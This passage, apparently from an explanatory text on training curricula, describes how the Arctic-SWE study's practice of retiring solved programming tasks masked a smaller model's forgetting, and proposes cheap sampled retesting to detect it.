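Choosing tasks by current success can also hide a loss of skill. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models on 7,500 programming tasks, mostly software fixes, and permanently retired any task that a model solved in all eight attempts. The training score kept counting retired tasks as successes so that it would not fall just because the remaining tasks were harder. It therefore could not show whether a model had later lost the ability to solve a retired task.

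The smaller model, with four billion weights, did best on a separate set of software problems after 250 training steps, when it solved 64.2% of them. Over the next 200 steps, that figure fell by 8.6 points, or 13.4%, while the training score fell by only 3.4%.

Liu and colleagues then retested a sample of the tasks that the model had retired by step 350. At step 350 it still scored about 0.95 on them, so it had mastered them, but by step 500 its score had fallen to about 0.85. Those tasks made up 44% of the total, so counting them as perfect inflated the training score by about 6.6 percentage points.

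A model with nine billion weights scored about 0.97 at both points, although it had trained on the same tasks under the same rules and had retired almost as many of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep its old skills while learning the remaining tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two models.

Absolute learning progress would not have helped, because an agent cannot detect a change in a success rate it has stopped measuring. The Minecraft scheduler detected forgotten skills only because it kept measuring success on every item.

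Retesting a random sample of retired tasks would take little extra compute. If the scores are treated as success rates, about 160 attempts per test are enough for a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 between two tests to equal three standard errors. One training step already uses 128 attempts, so a test every 50 steps would add about 2.5% to the total number of attempts.
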